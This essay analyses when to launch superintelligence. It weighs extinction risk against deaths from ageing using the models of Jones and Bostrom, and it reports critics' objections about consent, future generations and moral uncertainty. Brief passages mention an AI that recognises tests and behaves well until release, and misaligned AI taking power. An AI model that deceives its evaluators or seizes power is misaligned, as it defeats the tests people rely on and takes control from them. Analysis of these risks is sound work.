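Jones says deaths from disease and from extinction are "in the same units", since a person dies either way. Cutting the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5% would exactly offset a yearly extinction risk of 0.5%. The comparison between a year's deaths and 0.76 points of extinction risk relies on the same idea. Jones acknowledges that many people would reject it, because they think a 10% chance that everyone dies is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population.

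Growiec and Prettner (2025) explain one reason for this reaction in *The Paradox of Doom*. A purely selfish person has no reason to distinguish between the risk of their own death and the risk of extinction. But people who care about their descendants can expect some of their family to outlive them in ordinary times, whereas extinction would kill the whole family at once. If births exactly replace deaths, someone who cares about the whole family line discounts the future only for the risk of extinction, not for the risk of their own death. Many people now alive have preferences between these two, so a year's deaths would be worth less than 0.76 points of extinction risk to them.

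Jones found, to his surprise, that giving more weight to the future can make even larger risks acceptable. When he lowers the discount rate far enough, an AI that brings infinite income and halves the death rate is worth launching at an extinction risk of about 91%. In this case, lower mortality makes the discounted future about 11 times as valuable, so a one-in-eleven chance of survival is enough. The apparent conflict with Bostrom's advice to put safety first on the total view arises because Jones's planner must choose between launching now and never launching. Someone who could wait a year for a safer launch would lose almost none of the future's value.

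### Adding the option to wait

Jones recognises that it may be better to delay AI until safety work has made it less dangerous. Houlden tested a six-month pause that lowers the yearly extinction risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming AI brings 30% growth once it runs. The pause was worthwhile only when extra consumption lost value slowly as people grew richer and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9%. In the best case, it raised the discounted value of the future by 3.27%. When extra consumption loses value quickly, the planner runs the AI only briefly, so a slightly lower yearly risk has less benefit. Houlden also searched for the best length of pause, but in August 2025 he reported an error in the code. The corrected version favours pausing in cases where the original did not.

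Jones's richer model can also use the 20% launch risk that falls by a tenth each year. Here γ is 2, and growth is 10% after the launch and 2% before it. If AI only raises incomes, launching today is worse than never launching, because 20% is far above the acceptable risk of 4.9%. The best choice is to wait about 30 years, until the launch risk is below 1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk today is 29%, so launching now is better than never launching. Waiting about 13 years, until the launch risk is about 5%, is better still.

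## Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom's 2026 working paper quantifies the tradeoff he described in 2003 between the risk of dying of old age before a breakthrough and the risk of dying in a catastrophe. In most versions of its model, the best delay before launching superintelligence is a few years or less.

The paper leaves out possible future people. Bostrom planned to analyse the same choice from the standpoint of humanity's long-term survival, but dropped this because the paper was already long. He warns that nobody can pick the best date overall without that analysis. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation. When readers objected, he replied that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, but thought it might be one component of a more plausible view.

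### Surgery and Russian roulette

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without it, the patient might live several more months, with a small but cumulative daily risk of a fatal heart attack. The operation carries a much larger risk of death on the day, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. Waiting for a more skilful surgeon might improve the odds, though the patient could die first. Bostrom thinks some critics are wrong to compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play is safe.

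The analogy captures the structure of the choice well, but it exaggerates the urgency. A patient with months to live has far more reason to hurry than the average person alive today, who has about 40 years left. (A failed operation also kills only the patient who agreed to it, which is where many of the moral objections to the paper begin.)

### Launch now or never

The simplest version of the model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. If nobody ever launches, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's yearly chance of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, and the average rises to 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a launch risk of x, launching gives people a longer life expectancy when

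(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which rearranges to

x < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 = 97.1%

A launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone would therefore still slightly raise the average number of years people can expect to live. The threshold is so high because people who survived the launch could expect 35 times as many remaining years as they would have without superintelligence. If superintelligence added only 20 years, bringing the average to 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33%. If life after the launch were twice as good, the two thresholds would rise to 98.6% and 67%, respectively.

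Bostrom told one critic that it would be misleading to say the model makes a 97% risk acceptable. The model shows only the level of risk above which launching no longer increases life expectancy, and it leaves out several things that most people care about. He also notes that the threshold applies to the risk of human extinction. Misaligned AI might take power without killing everyone, so on the same assumptions the maximum tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher, plausibly 100%.

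The 20% risk in the recurring example is below both the 97% and the 33% thresholds, so launching today is better than never launching. As with Jones's planner, this comparison doesn't show whether launching today is better than launching in five years.

### When to stop waiting

To find the best launch date, Bostrom assumes that people face a constant yearly chance of death, m₀, before the launch and a lower one, m₁, after a successful launch. An average of 40 remaining years makes m₀ 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and an average of 1,400 makes m₁ 1/1,400, or 0.07%. Safety work reduces the launch risk continuously at a rate r, as in Binder's model.

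Suppose the launch risk has fallen to p, and consider what one more year of waiting does to the average person's life expectancy:

- It adds one year of ordinary life before the 1,400 years begin.
- It lowers the launch risk by about rp, which is worth 1,400 × rp years.
- It brings a chance m₀ of dying before the launch. That loses 1,400 years, but only in the 1 − p of cases where the launch would have succeeded.

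Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gains equal the loss:

1 + 1,400 × rp = 1,400 × m₀(1 − p)

Dividing by 1,400 turns the first term into m₁, and solving for p gives the launch risk at which to stop:

p = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

This closely resembles Binder's rule, but it uses each person's yearly chance of death instead of humanity's yearly chance of extinction. The waits are much shorter because the chance of death is far higher.

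In the recurring example, r is 0.105. While the launch risk is still 20%, another year of waiting would gain about 30.5 years of life expectancy per person and lose 28, so waiting is worthwhile. The stopping risk is

(0.025 − 0.0007) ÷ (0.025 + 0.105) = 18.6%

and the launch risk reaches that level after 8.1 months.

In the model, missing this date by a few years changes life expectancy only slightly. Launching at once gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years (80% of 1,400), launching after eight months gives 1,121, waiting two years gives 1,118, and waiting five gives 1,094. Compared with launching at once, a two-year delay therefore lowers life expectancy by about 0.2%, but it also reduces the chance that everyone dies from 20% to 16%. Anyone who gives even a little weight to future generations would probably prefer the delay.

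Assuming a lifespan longer than 1,400 years after launch would change the model's answer only slightly. Even if nobody died after launch, so that m₁ was zero, the stopping risk would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%, and the example's wait would shorten from eight months to five. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait would still be about nine years. One reader was therefore wrong to object that a figure of a million years would have made immediate launch the answer in all but extreme cases. The reader also called the 1,400 figure arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate the point. Assuming a much shorter lifespan makes a bigger difference. If people lived another 200 years on average, the best wait in the example would be two and a half years, and if they lived another 60, it would be almost 11.

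### Why slow and fast safety progress both favour an early launch

Bostrom calculated how long it is best to wait for a wide range of starting risks and rates of safety progress. The table gives some of his results, along with the stopping risk that the formula implies for each rate.

| Risk removed per year | Stopping risk | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
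| None | 97% | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

(A reader who rebuilt the model confirmed the 8.1 months and found a misprint in another cell. With a 95% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, the best wait is 31.4 years and not 14.3.)

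When safety work is slow, a year of it lowers the risk too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime. If it cuts the remaining risk by 1% a year, the first year of waiting lowers a 20% risk by only 0.2 percentage points, while 2.5% of the population dies. So the stopping risk is very high, and a launch risk of 20% is already far below it. When safety work is fast, it is worth continuing until the risk is very low. If it cuts the remaining risk by 90% a year, the risk falls from 20% to 1% in only 16 months.

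The best wait is longest when safety work reduces risk at a steady, intermediate rate. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait peaks at about 3.3 years, when safety work removes roughly a quarter of the remaining risk each year.

The upper rows show that if the launch risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year, people maximise their life expectancy by launching immediately. In this model, slow safety research is a reason to launch sooner, whereas someone pessimistic about both the danger and the prospects for safety research would usually see it as a reason to stop AI development. Stopping for good is best only when the risk is above 97% and isn't falling.

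### Discounting, better lives and caution

The basic model applies no discount rate. Bostrom also tries rates of 1.5%, 3% and 5% a year. At 3%, the 40 years that people have without AI are worth about 18 years of life today, and the 1,400 years after a successful launch are worth about 33. A successful launch is then worth less than twice as much as life without AI, down from 35 times as much. In the launch-or-never version, this lowers the highest risk worth taking from 97% to 44%.

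Discounting future years also lengthens the best wait. People who die before the launch miss centuries of life, but discounting makes those centuries count for little. A failed launch destroys the next few decades, which still count for much more. In the recurring example, discounting raises the best wait from eight months to 2.6 years.

Superintelligence might make life better as well as longer. If a year after the launch is worth two ordinary years, waiting delays that improvement, and the best choice in the example is to launch at once. But this effect is limited. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, even an infinitely good life would justify an immediate launch only if the risk were below 34%. Above that, another year of safety work raises people's chances of reaching the good life by enough to outweigh discounting and the chance of dying during the wait.

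A better life after launch also reverses the effect of discounting. With an 80% starting risk and no change in quality of life, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 14.9 years to 16.9. If life becomes twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 12.2 years to 10.1, because impatient people dislike waiting for the improvement.

The last adjustment is for caution. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, but someone who only maximises expected years would be indifferent to the offer. Bostrom therefore raises the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power of 0.74, a figure he takes from studies in health economics. Doubling that total then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would accept at most a 40% chance of death to double it.

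| Version of the model, with risk falling 10% a year | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.1 months | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good | none | 11.1 years |
| 3% discount rate, life ten times as good | none | 8.6 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good, cautious | 1.1 years | 12.5 years |

The 80% column is fairly stable, since most of the wait is spent bringing a very large risk down to a level where the adjustments start to matter. The 20% column varies more because 20% is close to the stopping risk in every version, so small changes put it on one side or the other. Even changing the amount of caution is enough to do this. Across the range of estimates that Bostrom uses, the cautious wait from 20% runs from about two months to almost two years.

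A launch can still be dangerous after a short or moderate wait. In the cautious version of the model, someone who starts from an 80% risk and waits 12.5 years launches with a 21% chance of killing everyone.

### A pause after AGI exists

Bostrom then drops the model's assumptions that someone could launch superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady rate. He divides the time before AGI's wide release into Phase 1, which lasts until AGI is technically ready to deploy, and Phase 2, which is any deliberate pause after that.

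He expects safety research to speed up when Phase 2 begins. Before then, researchers can study weaker systems and develop theories, but they don't know the design of the system that will matter. Once it exists, they can run it under restrictions, look for ways it fails, and use it to help with the research. He calls this burst of progress a "safety windfall", which cannot last because researchers solve the easiest problems first.

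In his scenarios, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months of the pause and 25% a year for the following year. The rate is then 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% after that. The first 1.3 years remove almost half of the risk that was left when AGI arrived. Bostrom uses these rates as illustrations and offers no data for them. The general idea is plausible, and it fits Amodei's argument against a pause in 2023. But a system capable enough to teach researchers about the danger could also be harder to study safely.

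The table applies Bostrom's results to the recurring example, in which risk falls by 10% a year until AGI arrives and again during the five years after the windfall. It uses the 3% discount rate, a life twice as good, and the cautious way of valuing extra years.

| Years until AGI | Best pause if risk today is 20% | Launch risk after that pause | Best pause if risk today is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
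| 0 | 1.3 years | 10% | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 3.6 months | 8% | 3.0 years |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 5% | 1.3 years |
| 20 | none | 2% | 3.6 months |

Many of the best pauses end after exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, because safety progress slows down at those points. A launch that isn't worthwhile while researchers are removing risk at 70% a year may become worthwhile when the rate drops to 25%. The exact lengths therefore depend on the schedule Bostrom chose. Under a different schedule, the reason to pause once the system is finished would still be that a month of waiting adds the most safety when researchers have just got it.

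He also asks what would be best if people could shorten Phase 1. If the risk today is 20%, the best plan is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, whether AGI was originally due in five, ten or twenty years. In the five-year case, people launch four years earlier than they otherwise would, at a risk of about 10% instead of 8%.

This is the basis for the paper's slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to slow down just before they scale it up and deploy it. Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could backfire. He also thinks that Phase 1 is harder to change than Phase 2, since technical difficulty and competition largely determine when AGI arrives.

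### If the pause changes the death rate

AI that is almost general might make the pause more dangerous, for example by helping people build biological weapons or by destabilising governments. It might also produce medical breakthroughs, but new treatments need long trials and take years to reach most patients. Bostrom therefore thinks that a sudden change in the death rate around this time is more likely to be an increase, which is a reason to keep the pause short.

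Effective anti-ageing treatment without superintelligence would change the answer much more. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for a much safer launch and face a lower risk of dying than they would in a ten-year wait today. This would be true even before anyone received the treatment, because the prospect of it would already raise everyone's life expectancy.

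In the recurring example with AGI five years away, the best pause is 3.6 months. If the death rate during the pause fell to one in 1,400 a year, the best pause would be 1.3 years, or 3.2 years with a discount rate of 1.5%. Doubling the death rate to one in 20 leaves the best pause at 3.6 months.

A reader of the forum version objected that the paper works through eight schedules of safety progress but never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough in longevity is. The criticism is fair, because a breakthrough could let people live past the 40 more years they would otherwise expect if the launch were delayed. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He sees that as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

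### Launching when the tests look good

A fixed launch date makes little sense if researchers will learn more about the danger as they go, so the final version of the model replaces the date with a policy that depends on test results.

In the model, nobody knows how dangerous AGI is when it arrives. The launch risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, for an average of 50%. Researchers run a test each time their work has removed another 20% of the remaining risk. A system with a risk of r fails the test with probability r.

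By the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40%. The estimate drops to 24% if the system passes, because the more dangerous possibilities become less likely, and rises to 64% if it fails. A single result does little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but repeated tests can separate a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible.

Testing can lengthen or shorten the wait. If AGI is five years away and progress is 10% a year, testing raises the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and cuts the average launch risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. If AGI is available immediately, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the launch risk, because people no longer hold back systems that keep passing the tests. In both cases people are better off on average, but only by 2% to 3%. Bostrom attributes the small gain to the weak and infrequent tests he assumed,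 and adds that real tests would also show researchers what to work on.

The model does not cover a system that recognises a test and behaves well until it is released. If a system could do this, passing a test would be little or no evidence that it is safe. Bostrom points out that tests are also useless if developers launch regardless of the results.

### Different people, different dates

The basic formula uses the average person's chance of death, but the best launch date depends heavily on age and health. Someone with ten years left has a yearly chance of dying of about 10%, which raises the stopping risk in the example to 48%. That person should want to launch today, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait four years. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide, so at that age they would gain only a better quality of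 life and protection against ageing later on.

People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually make the best launch date earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. Concern for relatives probably makes little difference overall, because a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers.

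If a life is complete at about seventy and gains little from further years, there is more reason to launch later, because the old have little to gain from superintelligence and the young could lose decades they still need. Bostrom suspects that people who hold this view confuse old age with the frailty and loneliness that now come with it, which a successful launch would remove. Many old people value more time highly even now. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

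### The death rate in the formula

The short waits depend on an assumed death rate that is much too high for the next few years. Bostrom uses a constant 2.5% yearly chance of death, more than three times the current rate of about 0.76%. The constant rate gives the right average length of life but places many deaths too early, because most people now alive are fairly young and most of their deaths are decades away. It implies that 22% of people now alive will die within ten years, compared with about 7% at the current rate.

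This hardly affects the choice between launching now and never launching, which depends on total years of life. It matters a great deal for the choice between launching now and launching in a few years, because the cost of waiting is the number of people who die during the wait. With 0.76% in the same formula, the stopping risk in the recurring example is

(0.0076 − 0.0007) ÷ (0.0076 + 0.105) = 6.1%

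and the best wait is about 11 years, compared with eight months.

That calculation goes too far in the other direction because it leaves out the ageing of the present population. A rough correction is to start the death rate at 0.76% and increase it by 3.7% a year, which keeps average remaining life at 40 years. The stopping rule still holds, using the death rate at the time of launch, and the best wait is a little over eight years.

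| Launch risk today, falling 10% a year | Constant 2.5% death rate | Constant 0.76% | 0.76% and rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | none |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years | 8 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 20 years | 15 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 24 years | 18 years |

Waiting also adds much more to life expectancy if the death rate rises over time. With a constant 2.5% rate, waiting eight months adds less than a year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years. With the rising rate, waiting eight years adds about 80 years and reduces the launch risk from 20% to 8%. Nobody seems to have published this comparison, and it doesn't come up in the long discussion under the forum version of the paper. The comparison is approximate because real death rates don't rise by the same percentage every year, but a more realistic pattern would shorten the wait to months only if it included far more deaths in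 the next decade.

Discounting weakens the correction. With a 3% discount rate and a life twice as good after the launch, using a constant 0.76% death rate changes the best choice in the example from launching at once to waiting about 2.4 years. Discounting then adds about four times as much as mortality to the yearly loss from waiting. Anyone who accepts those settings can still defend a fairly short wait, but mostly because they want the better life sooner, and much less because people are dying.

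The rising death rate also weakens the case for hurrying towards AGI. Suppose AGI is due in five years and a 1.3-year pause follows, with no discounting or improvements in quality of life. With the 2.5% death rate, getting AGI immediately instead raises life expectancy from 1,128 years to 1,215. With the rising rate, it lowers life expectancy slightly, from 1,251 years to 1,242, because five more years of ordinary safety work save more people than die during the wait. The case for a pause once AGI exists is unaffected, since it depends on how fast researchers can then make the system safer.

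## Objections to choosing a date for people now alive

Bostrom calculates his launch dates by adding up the years that people now alive can expect to live. He posted the paper on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, in early 2026. Many of the critics there questioned choosing a date by that total but did not dispute his arithmetic.

### What people want besides longer lives

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that ordinary people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. He thought the surgery analogy had the same flaw, since a planner chooses the date of the operation without regard to the patient's wishes.

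Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences but pointed out that concern for parents conflicts with concern for children. He thought AI could help people understand the world, which is already full of devices most people can't explain. He said the wish for humanity to continue belonged in the analysis of long-term survival he had put off.

That last reply is weak because the wish belongs to living people, so even an analysis confined to them should count it. A defender of person-affecting views argued similarly in the same discussion that if living people care strongly about humanity's survival, a view based on respecting their goals has to give that survival some weight.

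Giving even a modest weight to future generations makes the best launch date much later. The reader who rebuilt Bostrom's model supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations. In the example of a 20% launch risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from eight months to 11 years, and the launch risk falls to about 6%. People would still expect to live 1,008 more years. If they would give up half their life expectancy, they would wait at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's main table.

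Those results use his constant 2.5% death rate. If the death rate starts at its present level and rises as people age, the 10% sacrifice lengthens the wait from eight years to 22 and cuts the launch risk to 2%. The loss would be uneven, because about 23% of people now alive would die before a launch in 22 years, compared with 7% before a launch in eight, and they would get none of the survivors' gains.

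### How much the living care about the future

One critic compared the paper's standpoint to that of someone who wants to avoid death and doesn't mind killing other people to do it. The comparison is unfair to person-affecting views in general, and another commenter replied that some people who devote their lives to helping others hold such views sincerely. The critic later explained that the target was a narrower view, which counts only the experiences of living people and not their wishes about the future. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, an EA Forum essay, explains the appeal of person-affecting views by comparing the choice not to create a happy person to a victimless crime. It also gives the opposing thought, that future lives could contain the same joy, knowledge and love that make present ones worth living.

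Bostrom answered that philosophers often work out what a position implies without endorsing it. His earlier papers had done this for the total view, which is even further from how governments behave. He argued that voters and governments give little weight to people who might exist thousands of years from now, and not much to foreigners alive today. They spend far more on amenities for present citizens than on storing nuclear waste or preventing climate change, and they leave debts for later generations to pay.

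The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. Governments, for example, plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. A politician would surely call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until death. But if only the welfare of people now alive counts, there is no reason to object to that outcome.

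Another commenter doubted that people care strongly about humanity's long-term future, citing falling birth rates, saving and spending habits, and rising emissions after decades of climate debate. This evidence is indirect. People may have fewer children because housing is expensive, and they can want humanity to continue without wanting a large family.

The same commenter cited *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), in which Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked people in Britain and the United States to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants counted as finding extinction uniquely bad if they thought going from 80% dead to 100% was a bigger loss than going from nobody dead to 80%. Only about a quarter thought so. The commenter quoted the finding that people asked in the plainest way "do not find human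 extinction uniquely bad".

The answers depended on how the question was framed. Nearly half of participants found extinction uniquely bad when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them, which gives the critic's example some support. The share was about half when the question drew attention to long-term consequences, and about three-quarters when survival would lead to a very good future. People seem to focus on the immediate deaths unless something directs them to what comes later. These results don't fit either side's view very well, and participants weren't asked how large a risk of extinction they would accept in return for longer lives.

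### What earlier and later generations would choose

A critic argued that if people in the past had followed the same reasoning, they would have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom doesn't address this in his replies in the discussion, but his launch-or-never formula shows how far the objection applies.

Suppose people in 1800 had an average of 30 years left, and an inventor offered them a potion that would give everyone 1,400 years if it worked and kill everyone if it failed. Counting only their own years, they should have drunk it at any chance of success above

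30 ÷ 1,400 = 2.1%

So the formula implies that a person should refuse a potion with a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, but take one with a three-in-a-hundred chance. If the potion promised a million years, a chance of one in 33,000 would be enough. Discounting at 3% a year raises the required chance to nearly a half.

Someone with a strict person-affecting view can accept all this, because if the potion had failed, nobody would have been around to miss the next two centuries. But anyone who thinks the people of 1800 would have wronged somebody other than themselves by drinking it already gives some weight to people who don't yet exist.

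The reader who rebuilt the model raised the opposite worry, that each generation might postpone the launch for its own benefit and nobody would ever launch. For example, the optimal wait might be three years today and still be three years next year. In the basic version of the model, the optimal wait gets shorter because the launch risk falls over time. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the optimal wait is 9.4 years. A year later, the risk is 45% and the optimal wait is 8.4 years.

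Births keep holding down the living population's average death rate. With realistic death rates, people who had planned to wait eight years in the 20% example would therefore keep choosing to wait a little longer, adding about three years in all. Bostrom describes a worse possibility in a footnote, where the people with influence over the launch are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, so each new group has its own reasons for delay. He expects competition to prevent this unless a single country, company or international body controls the decision.

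### Who may take the risk

Bostrom's paper dismayed Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his thinking about AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He guesses that an average person, if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 would be worth taking to live to 1,000, would think the question was crazy rather than answer 20% or even 1%.

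A defender of the model might reply that people are confused about their own interests and would accept the risk if they thought clearly. Häggström calls this paternalism. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he rejects taking a 95% risk of killing everyone to give people a chance at long lives. He argues that nobody should build superintelligence without informed consent. Requiring consent from everyone on Earth would amount to a ban, so he asks for it from "a solid majority of the world's population". Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, an omission Häggström calls shockingly elitist.

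Bostrom partly answers this in his reply to Kulveit. He wrote that a patient has the final say over an operation but still needs somebody to work out the risks and benefits, and that the same analysis is useful for AI whoever ought to decide. He also expects the real decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. This is a good defence of writing the paper, but it doesn't settle whether a company may launch without asking anyone, which is what worries Häggström. He fears the paper will encourage Dario Amodei, whom he already suspects of being willing to go ahead without proper consent.

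Kulveit had a related worry that people would quote the surgery analogy and the slogan about harbours to support speed, then fall back on the paper's disclaimers when challenged. Bostrom admitted this was plausible and said he had never been good at keeping his work on message. Another critic pointed out that the paper often leaves out its own conditions. For example, it calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if the welfare of living people is all that matters.

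A worldwide vote would raise its own problems because the best date for each person depends heavily on age. A majority of younger voters could impose a wait that many older people wouldn't survive, and children, who have the most years of ordinary life to lose, couldn't vote.

Delay also affects people who never agreed to it. Barnett argues that slowing a technology usually takes coercion from above, and that the default should be the freedom to innovate. He sees no reason to think humanity would have been better off if Britain had industrialised far more cautiously. But the case for liberty is strongest when people risk their own lives, and launching a superintelligence exposes everyone to a risk of extinction, whereas early steam engines could kill only the people near them.

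Commenters on LessWrong argued about whether a slowdown harms the people who die waiting for cures or only denies them a benefit. One wrote that a cancer patient can sue the factory that released the carcinogen, but not a scientist for retiring a year before discovering a cure. A supporter of faster AI answered that a government that forbids the research is more like a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. The opponent agreed that the gunman harms the patient, but still blamed the disease for the deaths when regulation slows science.

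Adding up life-years counts a death the same whatever caused it, but the cause matters a great deal to someone who thinks killing is worse than failing to save. In the 20% example, launching after eight months carries an 18.6% chance that the developers kill everyone. The deaths during a longer wait come from illness and old age, and preventing them may not justify imposing that risk.

### Killing some people to extend the lives of others

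The reader who rebuilt the model found another problem in a footnote, where Bostrom says that launch risk can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97% risk could mean that 97% of people certainly die so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The expected life-years are the same as with a 97% chance of human extinction, but almost everyone would find this outcome monstrous.

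Bostrom replied that life expectancy isn't the only test of whether a risk is acceptable. The reader answered that the same comparison works for his more elaborate versions, because they all imply launching with some risk remaining. In the 20% example, the recommended launch risk of 18.6% corresponds to the certain death of about 1.5 billion people. The reader added that gambling with everyone's lives is in one way worse than killing 1.5 billion people, because the survivors could have descendants and rebuild.

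Bostrom also suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology proceed, even when the numbers match. Such killing would also leave some people dead and others with immense lifespans, and many people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance beforehand. Both differences are real, but they count against the partial killing and don't show that the gamble is acceptable. The objection to unequal outcomes gives no reason to mind extinction, which affects everyone equally.

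The underlying difficulty is that a total of life-years ignores who receives them. Another commenter asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got the longer lives. Average life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the highest launch risk worth taking would fall from 97% to about one in 80,000. That seems reassuring, but the benefits don't have to spread very far before the answer changes. If a share s of survivors live for 1,400 years and the rest for 40, a 20% launch risk is better than never launching when

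0.8 × (40 + 1,360 × s) > 40

The total favours a launch with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone whenever s, the share of people who get the long life, is above about 0.7%. That is one person in 136, even if the other 135 gain nothing. Bostrom's cautious version reduces the problem because it gives less value to each extra year in a life that is already long. His discussion of the worst off assumes that they would share in the benefits.

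A commenter called cousin_it objected that the model also leaves out an outcome worse than death: if powerful people align AI to themselves, everyone else could end up in permanent servitude. Another reader replied that there would be no economic reason for servitude once machines did every job better, but cousin_it was more worried about the desire to dominate. If we simply count years, a 5% chance of 1,400 years of servitude, each as bad as an ordinary year is good, cancels out a 5% chance of success. Never launching is therefore the better choice only if servitude is almost as likely as success. Even a much smaller chance of servitude is a reason to wait if people can use the time to reduce it.

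### The case for putting existing people first

Bostrom's supporters on LessWrong thought the critics were neglecting people now alive. One wrote that the billions who might lose years of life to a pause include the site's readers and their parents. This supporter argued that if more than 10²³ possible people count fully, everyone now alive counts for almost nothing, and that any moral view with that result is "ghastly". The supporter would reject such a view even if AI were more dangerous than it now seems.

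The number of possible people cancels out of Bostrom's 2003 argument, so it matters less than this objection suggests. The objection can still be made in another form, because the total view can justify delays so long that everyone now alive would die within the first century or so.

Barnett puts existing people first for a different reason. He thinks people can predict only short-term effects with much reliability. One of the LessWrong critics answered this kind of scepticism by saying that the distant future is usually hard to foresee, but anyone can tell that a country won't exist if everyone in it is dead. The critic is right about what follows extinction, but it is much less clear whether preventing extinction now changes anything in a billion years. Barnett's doubt therefore weakens the astronomical figures more than it weakens concern for the next few centuries.

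Barnett also points out that in most stories where AI kills everyone, it has extraordinary abilities, such as building machines as intricate as living cells, and that the same abilities could cure ageing. This is a good reason to expect large benefits if things go well, but it doesn't make that outcome more likely. His estimate that a ten-year delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths is too high, because at the current rate about 630 million people die in a decade from all causes.

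### Choosing while unsure which view is right

Many people find both views partly convincing. One way to decide is to treat moral uncertainty like any other kind, by giving each view a probability, multiplying it by how much is at stake under that view, and choosing the option with the highest total.

In the 20% example, with death rates that rise as people age, launching after 50 years instead of eight reduces the life expectancy of people now alive from about 1,200 years to 500, a loss of roughly 6 × 10¹² years across the whole population. It also cuts the launch risk from 8.6% to 0.1%. If the future would hold 10²³ people at a time for a billion years, that reduction in risk is worth about 8.5 × 10³⁰ years of life on the total view. Someone who gives the total view even one chance in a trillion of being right should therefore wait 50 years. Launching after eight years is better only if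 that chance is below about one in a quintillion (10¹⁸).

Suppose someone weights a person-affecting view and an impersonal view by their credence in each, then adds up the expected years of life. Their decision can then follow a view they almost entirely reject, simply because its numbers are bigger. This method also assumes that a year of life is the same unit of value on both views. A person-affecting view gives the lives of possible people no positive value, so it provides no way to convert between the two.

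A moral parliament avoids this by limiting each view's influence. Each view gets seats in proportion to how likely it seems, and imaginary delegates negotiate over what to do, because under a simple majority vote a view with 51% of the seats would decide everything. Bostrom had this idea in mind when he said that the person-affecting view might be one caucus among several.

A rough way to model a compromise is to score each option on each view, from 0 for the worst available to 1 for the best, and weight the scores by seats. The table does this for someone who gives 60% of the seats to the person-affecting view and 40% to the total view. The scores leave out other dangers during the wait.

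| Launch after | Launch risk | Life expectancy now | Person-affecting score | Total-view score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 20% | 1,120 years | 0.89 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 8 years | 8.6% | 1,200 years | 1 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 22 years | 2.0% | 1,080 years | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 50 years | 0.1% | 500 years | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

The 22-year wait wins narrowly because it is only slightly worse on each view than the best wait on that view, while the 50-year wait would be disastrous for people now alive. The eight-year wait wins if the total view has less than about a third of the seats, and the 50-year wait wins only if the total view has about 90% of them.

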